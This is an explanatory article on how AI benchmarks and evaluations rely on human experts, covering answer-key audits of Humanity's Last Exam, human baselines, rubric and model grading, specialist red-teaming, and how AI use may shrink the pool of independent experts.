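# How AI evaluation depends on human experts, and what happens if there are fewer of them

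## What human experts do in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how well it does it, or what harm it could help to cause. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and regulators have begun to use them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect such tests to strongly influence which general-purpose models the European Union classifies as carrying systemic risk under its AI Act (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). In a specialised field such as medicine, law or biology, the people who build the test have to know the field, and often so do the people who run it.

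The work of human experts is easy to miss in a sentence like "the model performs at expert level in biology". Such claims are common. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) makes one in its title. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reported that the company's current models "perform on par with human experts" in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Anthropic described how it arrived at that claim, so readers can trace the human judgments behind it.

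### The judgments behind "expert level"

BioMysteryBench is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI models. Each task is called an *item*, and BioMysteryBench has 99. In one item, the model gets RNA readings from two groups of samples and has to identify which gene the experimenters had knocked out in one group. To write the items, specialists had to find datasets, decide what to ask about them, and keep the questions close to something a working scientist would want to know.

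They also had to establish the correct answer to each question. A *gold label* is the answer that counts as correct when scoring a model, and the set of gold labels is the *answer key*. Biologists often draw different conclusions from the same noisy data, so Anthropic told its authors to ask about facts that somebody could establish by other means. For a question about which virus had infected a patient, the gold label comes from a PCR assay, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, while the model is given only RNA sequencing data. Each author also submitted a notebook showing that the data contained the signal.

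To find out what an expert would score, Anthropic also needed a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, to compare with a model's result. (A *baseliner* is a person paid to do benchmark tasks for this purpose.) It gave each question to up to five specialists, who worked from scratch. Anthropic classed a question as human-solvable if at least one specialist found the answer, which was true of 76 questions. It asked other experts whether the remaining questions were faulty or just hard, then removed four as faulty and kept 23. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the test, scored 82.6% on the human-solvable questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, and about 30% on the other 23.

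How much "on par" means therefore depends on who was on the panel. The Decoder notes that a larger or differently composed panel might have solved some of the 23. An item also counts as "human-solvable" if just one of as many as five people solved it, so a typical panel member working alone could have scored well under 100% on those 76 items. The model's score of 82.6% thus does not mean that it has four-fifths of an expert's ability.

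BioMysteryBench asks for short answers that a scorer can look up. Much professional work has no such answer, so experts write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an open-ended response. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 750 research tasks scored this way. The accompanying paper, *LifeSciBench* by Liu, Ho and colleagues, includes the rubric for a task in which the model must sort regions of a tissue slide from a cervical cancer sample by cell type and recommend targeted drugs. A response earns 10 points for recognising two of the groups as tumour. It earns 3 for warning that checkpoint inhibitors, a class of immunotherapy, may do little for this patient because the slide shows no distinct cluster of immune cells.

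A group of 173 scientists wrote the LifeSciBench tasks and their 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. All had doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Every accepted task went through two or more rounds of expert review, and reviewers required either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists in the area. A separate group of 453 experts then judged whether the tasks resembled real work. The headline pass rate also depends on a human decision, because OpenAI set the pass mark at 70% of the points. Its GPT-Rosalind model passed 36.1% of the tasks, while the model's average score was 57.6%.

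Somebody still has to apply the rubric to each response, or something does. A *model grader* is an AI model that scores other models' answers in place of a person. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for instance, a model grader reads simulated conversations with a chatbot and decides whether the chatbot's behaviour passes each criterion. The researchers asked a panel of 19 experts to judge a sample of the same conversations, and the grader agreed with the majority human verdict in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

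κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the observed agreement and e the agreement to expect by chance. The reported kappa of 0.667 implies that e was one half, so the grader covered two-thirds of the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement. Without the experts' verdicts nobody could have worked that out.

When a model is claimed to have expert-level biology skills, evaluators also ask what a malicious person could do with it. In *specialist red-teaming*, experts in a field probe a model to find out whether it can help cause serious harm in that field. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours probing it by hand. SecureBio also tested the model on fixed question sets and ranked it against experts' earlier scores.

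### Once, at each update, or at every test

SecureBio could reuse the experts' recorded scores, but it needed the three biologists themselves for the probing. For any evaluation, it matters whether experts are needed only when it is built, again at each update, or every time someone tests a model. Eriksson and colleagues note that people always help create the gold labels, but an automated benchmark then runs without direct human intervention, whereas in red-teaming people take part in the test itself.

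An answer key records the result of an expert's judgment, so it can be used for scoring without the expert. Suppose a geneticist has established which gene was missing from a set of samples, and colleagues have checked the finding. A few lines of code can then compare any model's answer with the name of that gene, even after the geneticist retires.

An AI evaluation can need experts even when a program does the scoring. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark of 129 problems that use simulated data. Because OpenAI simulated the data, it knew the true answers, and a program can score responses against them without human judgment. Before the first test, OpenAI still sent 82 of the problems to outside specialists, who judged whether the problems were realistic and whether the data allowed a solver to identify the answer.

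An answer key that stays correct can still stop being useful. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple formula for how well an item separates the leading models from one another:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. φ is highest when the two are equal and decreases as they move apart. The last term, z, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, perhaps because it has leaked into training data. As models improve, c exceeds θ, every leading model gets the item right, and d approaches zero. Somebody then has to write harder items. Esposito and Zhang assume that each increase in difficulty costs more than the one before, because fewer people can write items that hard.

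The formula doesn't account for how quickly benchmarks become too easy to compare the best models. GeneBench-Pro gives some idea of the speed. When OpenAI began building its predecessor, the company's best model scored below 5%. By the end of June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% on the harder new version, and OpenAI thought models might saturate it by the end of the year. The demand for harder questions also led to Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of very difficult questions written by experts. A benchmark that needs its experts "once" may therefore need them again quite soon to remain useful for comparing the best models.

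Human baselines can also be reused. Once specialists have taken a test, evaluators can compare each new model's scores with theirs as long as the questions stay the same. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model beat every human expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge benchmarks. One of these, World-Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its existing questions will remain usable whatever those specialists do next, but very few people could write new ones.

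How much expert time grading takes depends on who does it. If experts score the responses themselves, as in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, every new model takes more of their time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) ranks expert annotation as the best form of human evaluation but considers it too slow and costly for continuous use, and observes that teams mostly use experts to calibrate cheaper measures. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) proposes writing down the experts' reasoning as explicit standards that model graders can apply continuously. But Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, regard expert-made reference data as essential for checking a model grader, and describe systems that pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to clinicians. A sensible evaluator would also recheck the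 grader after changing it or the rubric, so experts would do most of their work at each update instead of at every test.

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The same few teaching specialists supplied example conversations, helped write the criteria and reviewed the chatbot's output alongside an AI grader. The repetitive tasks tired them, and when their contributions ran short, the developers turned to data augmentation, which creates more examples from a small set.

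Red-teaming is hard to save for reuse because much of its value lies in the follow-up questions. A virologist reads the model's reply, notices that it has left out a step or revealed more than it should, and decides what to ask next. The transcript records questions that suited one model. A later model will reply differently, perhaps at the second turn, and from then on the old transcript is little help. Evaluators can reuse the parts that do not depend on the model's replies. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, gives refusal testing as an example of red-teaming that a program can carry out, in which the program sends a prepared list of dangerous requests and counts how many the model declines. Such a list is in effect a benchmark, and like other benchmarks it becomes less useful over time.

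| Expert work | When the evaluation needs an expert | What evaluators can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Once per item; again at each update, when models have solved or memorised the old items | The items |
| Checking answers | Once per item; again when items change or someone disputes an answer | The answer key |
| Setting a human baseline | Once per version of the benchmark | The experts' scores |
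| Grading by hand | At every test | The rubric, and past grades for checking a model grader |
| Supervising a model grader | At the start; again when the rubric or the grader changes | The rubric and the experts' reference grades |
| Specialist red-teaming | At every test of a new model | Transcripts and fixed lists of prompts |

### The supply of experts

A field's *expert pool* is the people who can do its work to a professional standard without AI help. In virology, it includes a researcher who can work out unaided why a cell culture failed, but not a colleague with the same degree who needs a chatbot to do so. Working without AI help matters because an evaluation compares the model with something independent of it. If a person taking a test to set the human baseline secretly consults a chatbot, the baseline partly measures the chatbot. Similarly, an expert checking the test's answers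 who trusts a model's explanation can copy the model's mistake into the answer key.

AI could reduce the number of experts in two ways. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as when a radiologist lets software do the first reading of every scan for years and then reads less accurately without it. *Missed training* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. For example, a junior lawyer who has only corrected a model's contracts may never learn to draft one. Deskilling reduces the number of experts evaluators can call on today, while the effects of missed training would appear years later, when today's experts retire and evaluators need others to write new test items.

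The evaluations in the table depend on people who can do the work without AI. If AI is widely used, there may be fewer of them.

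## Writing expert-level questions and checking the answers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is an unusually well-documented case of experts writing questions at the limit of their fields. It reports figures for each stage of producing its 2,500 questions, and several groups have since audited the answers.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, ran the project with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They wanted harder questions because the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older, widely used exam.

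### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. The prizes covered only 550 questions, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 published questions won no money.

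Each question needed one short answer that a program could check and that a web search would not turn up. Question writers had to submit a written solution and could draw on their own unpublished research. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%.

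Before an author could submit a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 (19%) produced a question that passed this test. The share of questions that eventually passed was presumably higher, since an author could rework a question that a model had solved and try it again.

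Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read the 13,000 questions. They reviewed each question one to three times and suggested ways to make it clearer. About 6,000 questions (46%) passed this round as candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 of these (42%) for the public set, and kept a separate private set to detect models that had memorised the public questions. The public set contains one question for every 28 attempts.

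The reviewers did not have to establish that the answers were right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the benchmark, includes the reviewers' instructions, which were to spend three to five minutes on each question and not to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five. At that pace, reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times each would take between 650 and 3,250 hours. If a proper check takes an hour, which seems modest for a question that needs graduate training, checking every question once would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

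Light checking is riskier than usual here because the models must fail a question for it to go to reviewers. If the author's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to have failed, and the question will look hard. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,800, had a wrong answer in the key and that no model ever matched one. All 2,800 would pass the difficulty filter and make up 22% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, so the filter would have multiplied the share of wrong answers by more than five.

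Other experts answered the questions in GPQA, an earlier benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Experts who had a doctorate in the field, or were studying for one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour on average and had unrestricted access to the web.

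Random guessing would score 25%, so the gap in knowledge is wider than it looks. If people who don't know an answer pick an option at random, a score s implies that they know a share k of the answers, where

s = k + (1 − k) / 4.

This gives 53% for the experts and 12% for the others. The gap was meant to show that the questions require training in the field and that a search engine is no substitute. GPQA was also meant to help study how people could supervise a model on questions whose answers they cannot check themselves, and questions that capable outsiders get wrong are useful for this.

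The experts themselves scored 65%, but when an expert disagrees with the answer key, either may be wrong. GPQA Diamond addresses this by keeping only the 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Two experts reaching the author's answer on their own is much stronger evidence for it than a reviewer spending five minutes with the author's solution. However, this method requires finding two more specialists for every question and discarding more than half the questions.

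### How many of HLE's answers are wrong

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the best-known audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and it blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the audit covered 321 questions and used FutureHouse's own literature agent, Crow, alongside independent specialists. The audit found support for about half of the answers, and the verdict on another fifth depended on interpretation.

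One of the disputed questions asks how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The HLE answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and concluded that the pharmacist should use an ampoule immediately. An outside expert agreed. FutureHouse also found an online slide presentation that could easily lead a reader to the one-hour answer, and observed that AI research tools often make the same mistake.

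HLE's organisers arrived at lower figures. Before the release, they recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student disputed an answer, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then removed or rewrote questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise on a new sample of 200. They finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

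The organisers later reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had in effect challenged them to do, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to mark a question as disputed. The interval around FutureHouse's estimate of 29% begins at 25.3%, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how disputed questions were counted.

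*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* defends the stricter rule on the grounds that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed. It adds that some answers come from a question author's own experiments, which an outsider cannot look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. This last point matters for a question about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen to eat. The listed answer is nectar. FutureHouse looked for reports of snakeflies eating nectar and found no good ones. But the question's author had eliminated most of the other options because they named species from New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies, so nectar could be the best option on the list even if the evidence for it is poor.

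The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It certified 668 as sound in their original form, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and the author's reasoning. Several leading models then attempted it eight times, and a team of internal reviewers weighed the results. When a question seemed faulty but fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the internal reviewers chose between or combined them.

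Zhai and colleagues required positive evidence before certifying a question, so a question could fall short even if nobody had found an error in it. Some of their repairs also changed only the question author's reasoning, which doesn't affect a model's score. Their results therefore don't show that 73% of HLE is wrong.

Their test results allow a fairer comparison with the other audits. The repairs raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 7.8 percentage points across all the text-only questions, and by 29.9 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. The unchanged questions did not contribute to the increase, so the changed ones must make up about 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also gives 26%. This is close to FutureHouse's figure, but the 26% covers every subject, counts faulty wording as well as wrong answers, and leaves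 out any errors among the 689 unresolved questions.

| Auditor | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's organisers | Sample of 200, all subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with a reply from the author | About 18% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer disagreed | 25% |
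| FutureHouse | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicted the answer | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions, all subjects | Auditors changed the wording or the answer | About 26%, calculated from scores |

The unresolved questions show where the auditors lacked suitable experts. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, the specialists could usually decide whether an answer was right. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, they accepted 60% of the answers and rejected 37%, leaving very few undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. Zhai and colleagues tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and left questions from fields that are harder to check unresolved. Each of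 the 689 unresolved questions has a tag naming the kind of specialist needed to settle it. Most of the experts they hired already held a master's degree or a doctorate.

AI tools made both outside audits more practical. An agent can search the literature on 321 obscure questions far faster than a panel of biologists could, and disagreement between a group of models and the key can show experts which questions most need checking. Zhai and colleagues treated such disagreement as a reason to recheck a question and did not take agreement as proof. Experts made the final decision in their project, but models also drafted repairs, compared competing drafts and audited the repaired questions. An expert who has just seen several strong models agree may be reluctant to overrule them, even when they share a mistake.

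One of the published repairs looks debatable for a different reason. It concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. The question was what share would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The question writer's answer was slightly less than all of it, because graphics chips use different routines for drafting and checking, and these round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it, as the mathematics of the algorithm implies. An engineer who had run the test might well prefer the original answer, which depends on the kind of hands-on knowledge that HLE's organisers said outsiders would find hard to verify.

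All the auditors had something at stake. The organisers were defending their own benchmark, and FutureHouse was demonstrating its own agent. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that builds its Qwen models, and a developer benefits when an audit attributes its models' failures to the test. There is no sign that they favoured Qwen in particular, since their repairs raised Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score by 8.2 points and the scores of the other models in their main comparison by between 7.8 and 11.5. However, an answer key that favoured AI models' answers in general would raise all the scores, and comparing models would not reveal it.

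### How wrong answers change a score

A simple formula shows why the dispute over 15% or 29% matters to anyone reading a model's results. Let r be the share of flawed items in a benchmark, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and b the rate at which it happens to match the wrong answers in the key. Then

observed score = (1 − r)a + rb.

Suppose 18% of the items have wrong answers in the answer key, and a model gets 80% of the sound items right and matches the wrong answer on 5% of the flawed ones. Its observed score is 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.665, or 66.5%. A perfect model that never matched a wrong answer would score 82%. The flaws also shrink the differences between models. If two models match wrong answers equally often, a true gap of 10 percentage points between them will appear as 8.2 points.

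A reader who sees only the 66.5% score has to estimate the model's accuracy on sound items, and the estimate depends on which audit the reader believes. If r is 15.4%, the estimate is 78%, and if r is 29%, it is 92%. Many people would call a model with 92% accuracy an expert but hesitate to say so at 78%.

A score can also be too high to be credible. If 18% of the items really are flawed, a model can reach 90% only by matching at least 44% of the wrong answers in the key. The model might have seen the key during training or learned the same misconceptions as the question writers. The audit might also have overstated the number of flaws.

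The table applies the formula to real models' results on HLE-Verified. The first four columns of scores come from Zhai and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the formula with r at 26%, gives each model's accuracy on the questions whose wording and answer stayed the same. All figures are percentages for text-only questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after repairs | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, after repairs | Unchanged questions |
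|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

The repairs raised every score but didn't change the order of these five models, so the original HLE was a better guide to the models' ranking than to the extent of their knowledge. The last two columns show that Grok 4.1 Fast answered 43% of the changed questions correctly after the repairs, but only about 24% of the unchanged ones. One likely reason is that HLE only accepted questions the models got wrong, so a fairly easy question could get in if its official answer was wrong. Once that answer was corrected, models could easily get the question right. Models also helped with the repairs, which may have made the new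 answers closer to what models tend to say. The unchanged questions also include unresolved ones, whose answers may be wrong. The scores don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

Checking each answer more than once is the obvious way to reduce r. Suppose a reviewer judges an answer correctly 85% of the time. If three such reviewers work independently and the majority decides, the verdict is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

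0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94.

Taking the majority view of three reviewers cuts the error rate from 15% to 6%, and using five would bring it down to about 3%. Requiring a majority also avoids the false alarms that come from acting on a single objection. With three reviewers of this quality, there is a 39% chance that at least one will wrongly object to a sound answer, which helps explain why the organisers' figure rose when one objection was enough.

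The calculation holds only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose all three accept the same chatbot's verdict on half the questions, and the chatbot is also right 85% of the time. On those questions three reviewers are no better than one, and the majority is right only 89% of the time overall. The reviewers must also know the subject. If a question is so specialised that each of them would be right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 35% of the time, and adding reviewers makes the verdict worse. Often, very few people know enough to review the questions that most need a second opinion.

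### Keeping a benchmark useful

When HLE came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it and o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text-only questions. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the best scores are probably well above that now.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a hard test can become too easy. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in its most difficult section, Tier 4. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

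The FrontierMath result also suggests that the benchmark's answer key is largely correct. By the formula above, a model that never matches a wrong answer can score 97.6% only if no more than 2.4% of the items are flawed. Mathematical answers are easier to check than answers about what snakeflies eat, because a mathematician can work through a disputed solution line by line, and a computer can check some proofs.

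For HLE at least, it has been easier to find people who will write a question than people who will spend an hour checking someone else's. After the release, HLE's organisers reopened the system to late contributors, received thousands of submissions, and reviewed them by hand to build a second private set. They also ran a bug bounty for the public to report errors, and looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, removing those that were easy to look up. They announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to once models approach the highest score that the original's faulty answers allow.

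The corrections have also created a smaller problem because HLE now has several versions. FutureHouse released a vetted subset called Bio/Chem Gold, and HLE-Verified is a further version of the full set. Gemini 3 Pro scores 40% on the original text-only questions and 48% on the repaired ones. Anyone comparing two models on HLE needs to know that both were tested on the same version.

Few benchmarks get much attention after publication. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, which test for problems such as toxic or biased output. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published and treated writing new prompts as ongoing work. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the time and money required and the lack of any reward.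 One of them had intended to maintain his benchmark but gave up because he could not tell whether anybody was using it.

Another of the five, who works on mental health, said a good answer key can take a lot of expert time. Clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, so his team held training sessions and group discussions and then had them label the data in several rounds. Finding times when they were all available was extremely hard. An update would also need new data, which he found hard to get.

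Five people recruited largely through the researchers' professional contacts cannot represent the whole field, and judging harm differs from checking a fact about chemistry. But the incentives they described also exist outside safety. Writing a new benchmark brings a publication and, in HLE's case, a share of the prize money, while rechecking an old one usually brings neither. Li and colleagues point out that software developers use version numbers and notices to tell users when a package is out of date. Benchmark developers have no such convention, and researchers keep citing and reusing old datasets long after conditions have changed.

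## Measuring how well people do without AI

An answer key lets evaluators count a model's correct answers, but they need a human baseline to judge whether the count is high. Developers sometimes leave one out. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a chart comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores from earlier studies to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

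The added scores were not quite comparable, as Reed and colleagues point out. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct statement in a list, while Gemini only had to choose one correct option. This made the experts' test much harder, because a random guess among five statements has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the right option but only a 1 in 32 chance of picking the right combination. The format also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied at 59% when they had to pick one option, but scored 35% and 44% when they had to find all the correct ones.

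### How to run a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests of this kind. It covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a badly run baseline. But each item on human baselines corresponds to a decision evaluators have to make, so the checklist is also a rough guide to running them.

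Evaluators start by deciding who counts as an expert. Under STREAM, they report how many people took part, their fields and qualifications, and how they were recruited, including any likely source of bias, such as drawing everyone from one research group. They then match people to tasks, set a time limit and decide which tools to allow. They need to pay enough for people to try hard, since a bored or hurried expert scores badly and makes the model look more capable than it is. Finally, they choose how to summarize the scores, give the margin of error, and list any differences between the human test and the model's.

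*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these decisions. The benchmark has three computer-based tasks in molecular biology, including writing a program for a laboratory robot that mixes liquids. Baseliners needed a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of hands-on molecular biology, and two years of programming in Python. The team checked their résumés, paid them $200 for each task they finished, and gave them up to five hours for each.

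*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments in AI research and interpret the results. All of them had the same assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, to write and run the code, but the human researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the findings. They therefore worked without AI only on the skill being tested, which is a practical compromise in a field where few people still write all their own code. A researcher's result could still depend on how clearly they explained an experiment to the assistant.

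| Decision | ABC-Bench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Biologists who can program | Researchers with experience directly related to the task |
| How many | 9 to 13 scored attempts per task | 24 people across 8 tasks, at least 2 per task |
| Preparation | None reported | 4 to 16 hours of paid reading |
| Time limit | 5 hours | 40 hours of computing on one chip, or 120 hours in all |
| Use of AI | Banned | Allowed for coding only |
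| Human score | Mean and median | Best attempt on each task |

The biologists' mean scores on the three ABC-Bench tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They spent 175 hours in total, or about five hours per attempt, so most must have used nearly all the time available. Some might have done much better with a second day. They earned roughly $40 an hour, regardless of the quality of their work. By contrast, experts in a hypothetical example in STREAM earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores.

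More time and money would probably have raised the human scores, but on two tasks people could at most have tied with the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on one of these tasks in all ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same on the other.

### Keeping AI out

Liu and colleagues hired their biologists through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and used its screenshot feature to check that they were not using AI. They also compared each submission with answers from models. Neither check is fully reliable. Screenshots do not show whether someone is using AI on a phone, and comparing answers becomes less useful as models improve, because an honest expert's correct answer may look much like a model's.

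Ordinary tools also include AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little biology experience, some with AI and some without. They told the group without AI to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid the AI-written summaries above the search results. The researchers logged all use of models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Most participants who answered written questions worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for doing well, so they had little reason to cheat.

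Paying experts a bonus for high scores encourages them to work harder, but it also rewards those who secretly ask a chatbot. Evaluators could offer bonuses more safely in supervised sessions, but these are harder to arrange for specialists who live far apart.

Tests that ban AI can also restrict other kinds of help. In the tests that Zhang et al. used, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. A virologist whose experiment has failed would normally ask a colleague. Barring colleagues makes it easier to interpret the score as one person's knowledge, but the score probably understates what a working laboratory can do.

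### Turning several people's answers into one score

Suppose five experts answer every question on a test, and each has a 40% chance of getting any given question right, independently of the others. Their mean score is 40%. If evaluators count a question as solved when at least one expert gets it right, as Anthropic did when sorting the questions in BioMysteryBench, the panel scores

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92, or 92%.

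The panel scores 32% if at least three of the five have to be right. A model that scores 60% would beat the panel on two of these measures and score far below it on the third.

Using the best person's score raises a different problem, because that score tends to go up as more people take part. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five scores 1.16 above it. TasteVal had an average of three people per task, so its "expert baseline" is the best of a small group, and more researchers of the same quality would probably have raised it.

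Even so, the best model beat this baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the human researchers needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. They averaged the model's results over six attempts per task but used only the best human attempt, which favoured the humans. The interval is wide partly because there were few tasks.

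Accuracy alone can also miss an important difference between people and models. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and models to predict the results of recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They recruited these experts separately from the ones who had written the questions. The experts were right about 20% of the time and the models between 14% and 26%, but the experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly. They were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models were right around 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts would therefore be far more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments it can skip.

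### Why virologists answer only some of the questions

An expert on influenza viruses may know little about poxviruses, and their wrong answers about poxviruses wouldn't show what poxvirus specialists know. SecureBio therefore gave experts only questions that suited their expertise when it measured human baselines for its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and its broader Molecular Biology Capabilities Test.

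The AI developer Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its Beam model scored 61% on the human pathogen test, where the median expert scored below 31%, and 48.5% on the molecular biology test, where the median was below 33%. Models answer all the questions, but Reflection notes that the human figures come from subsets matched to each expert.

Matching questions to experts' fields can change whether a model outperforms the human baseline. Suppose a virology test has equal numbers of influenza and poxvirus questions. An influenza specialist would get 40% of the influenza questions and 10% of the poxvirus questions right, and a poxvirus specialist would do the reverse. The baseline is 40% if each answers only questions in their own field, and 25% if both take the whole test. A model that scores 35% on each half would beat both specialists on the whole test but score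 lower than each of them in their own field.

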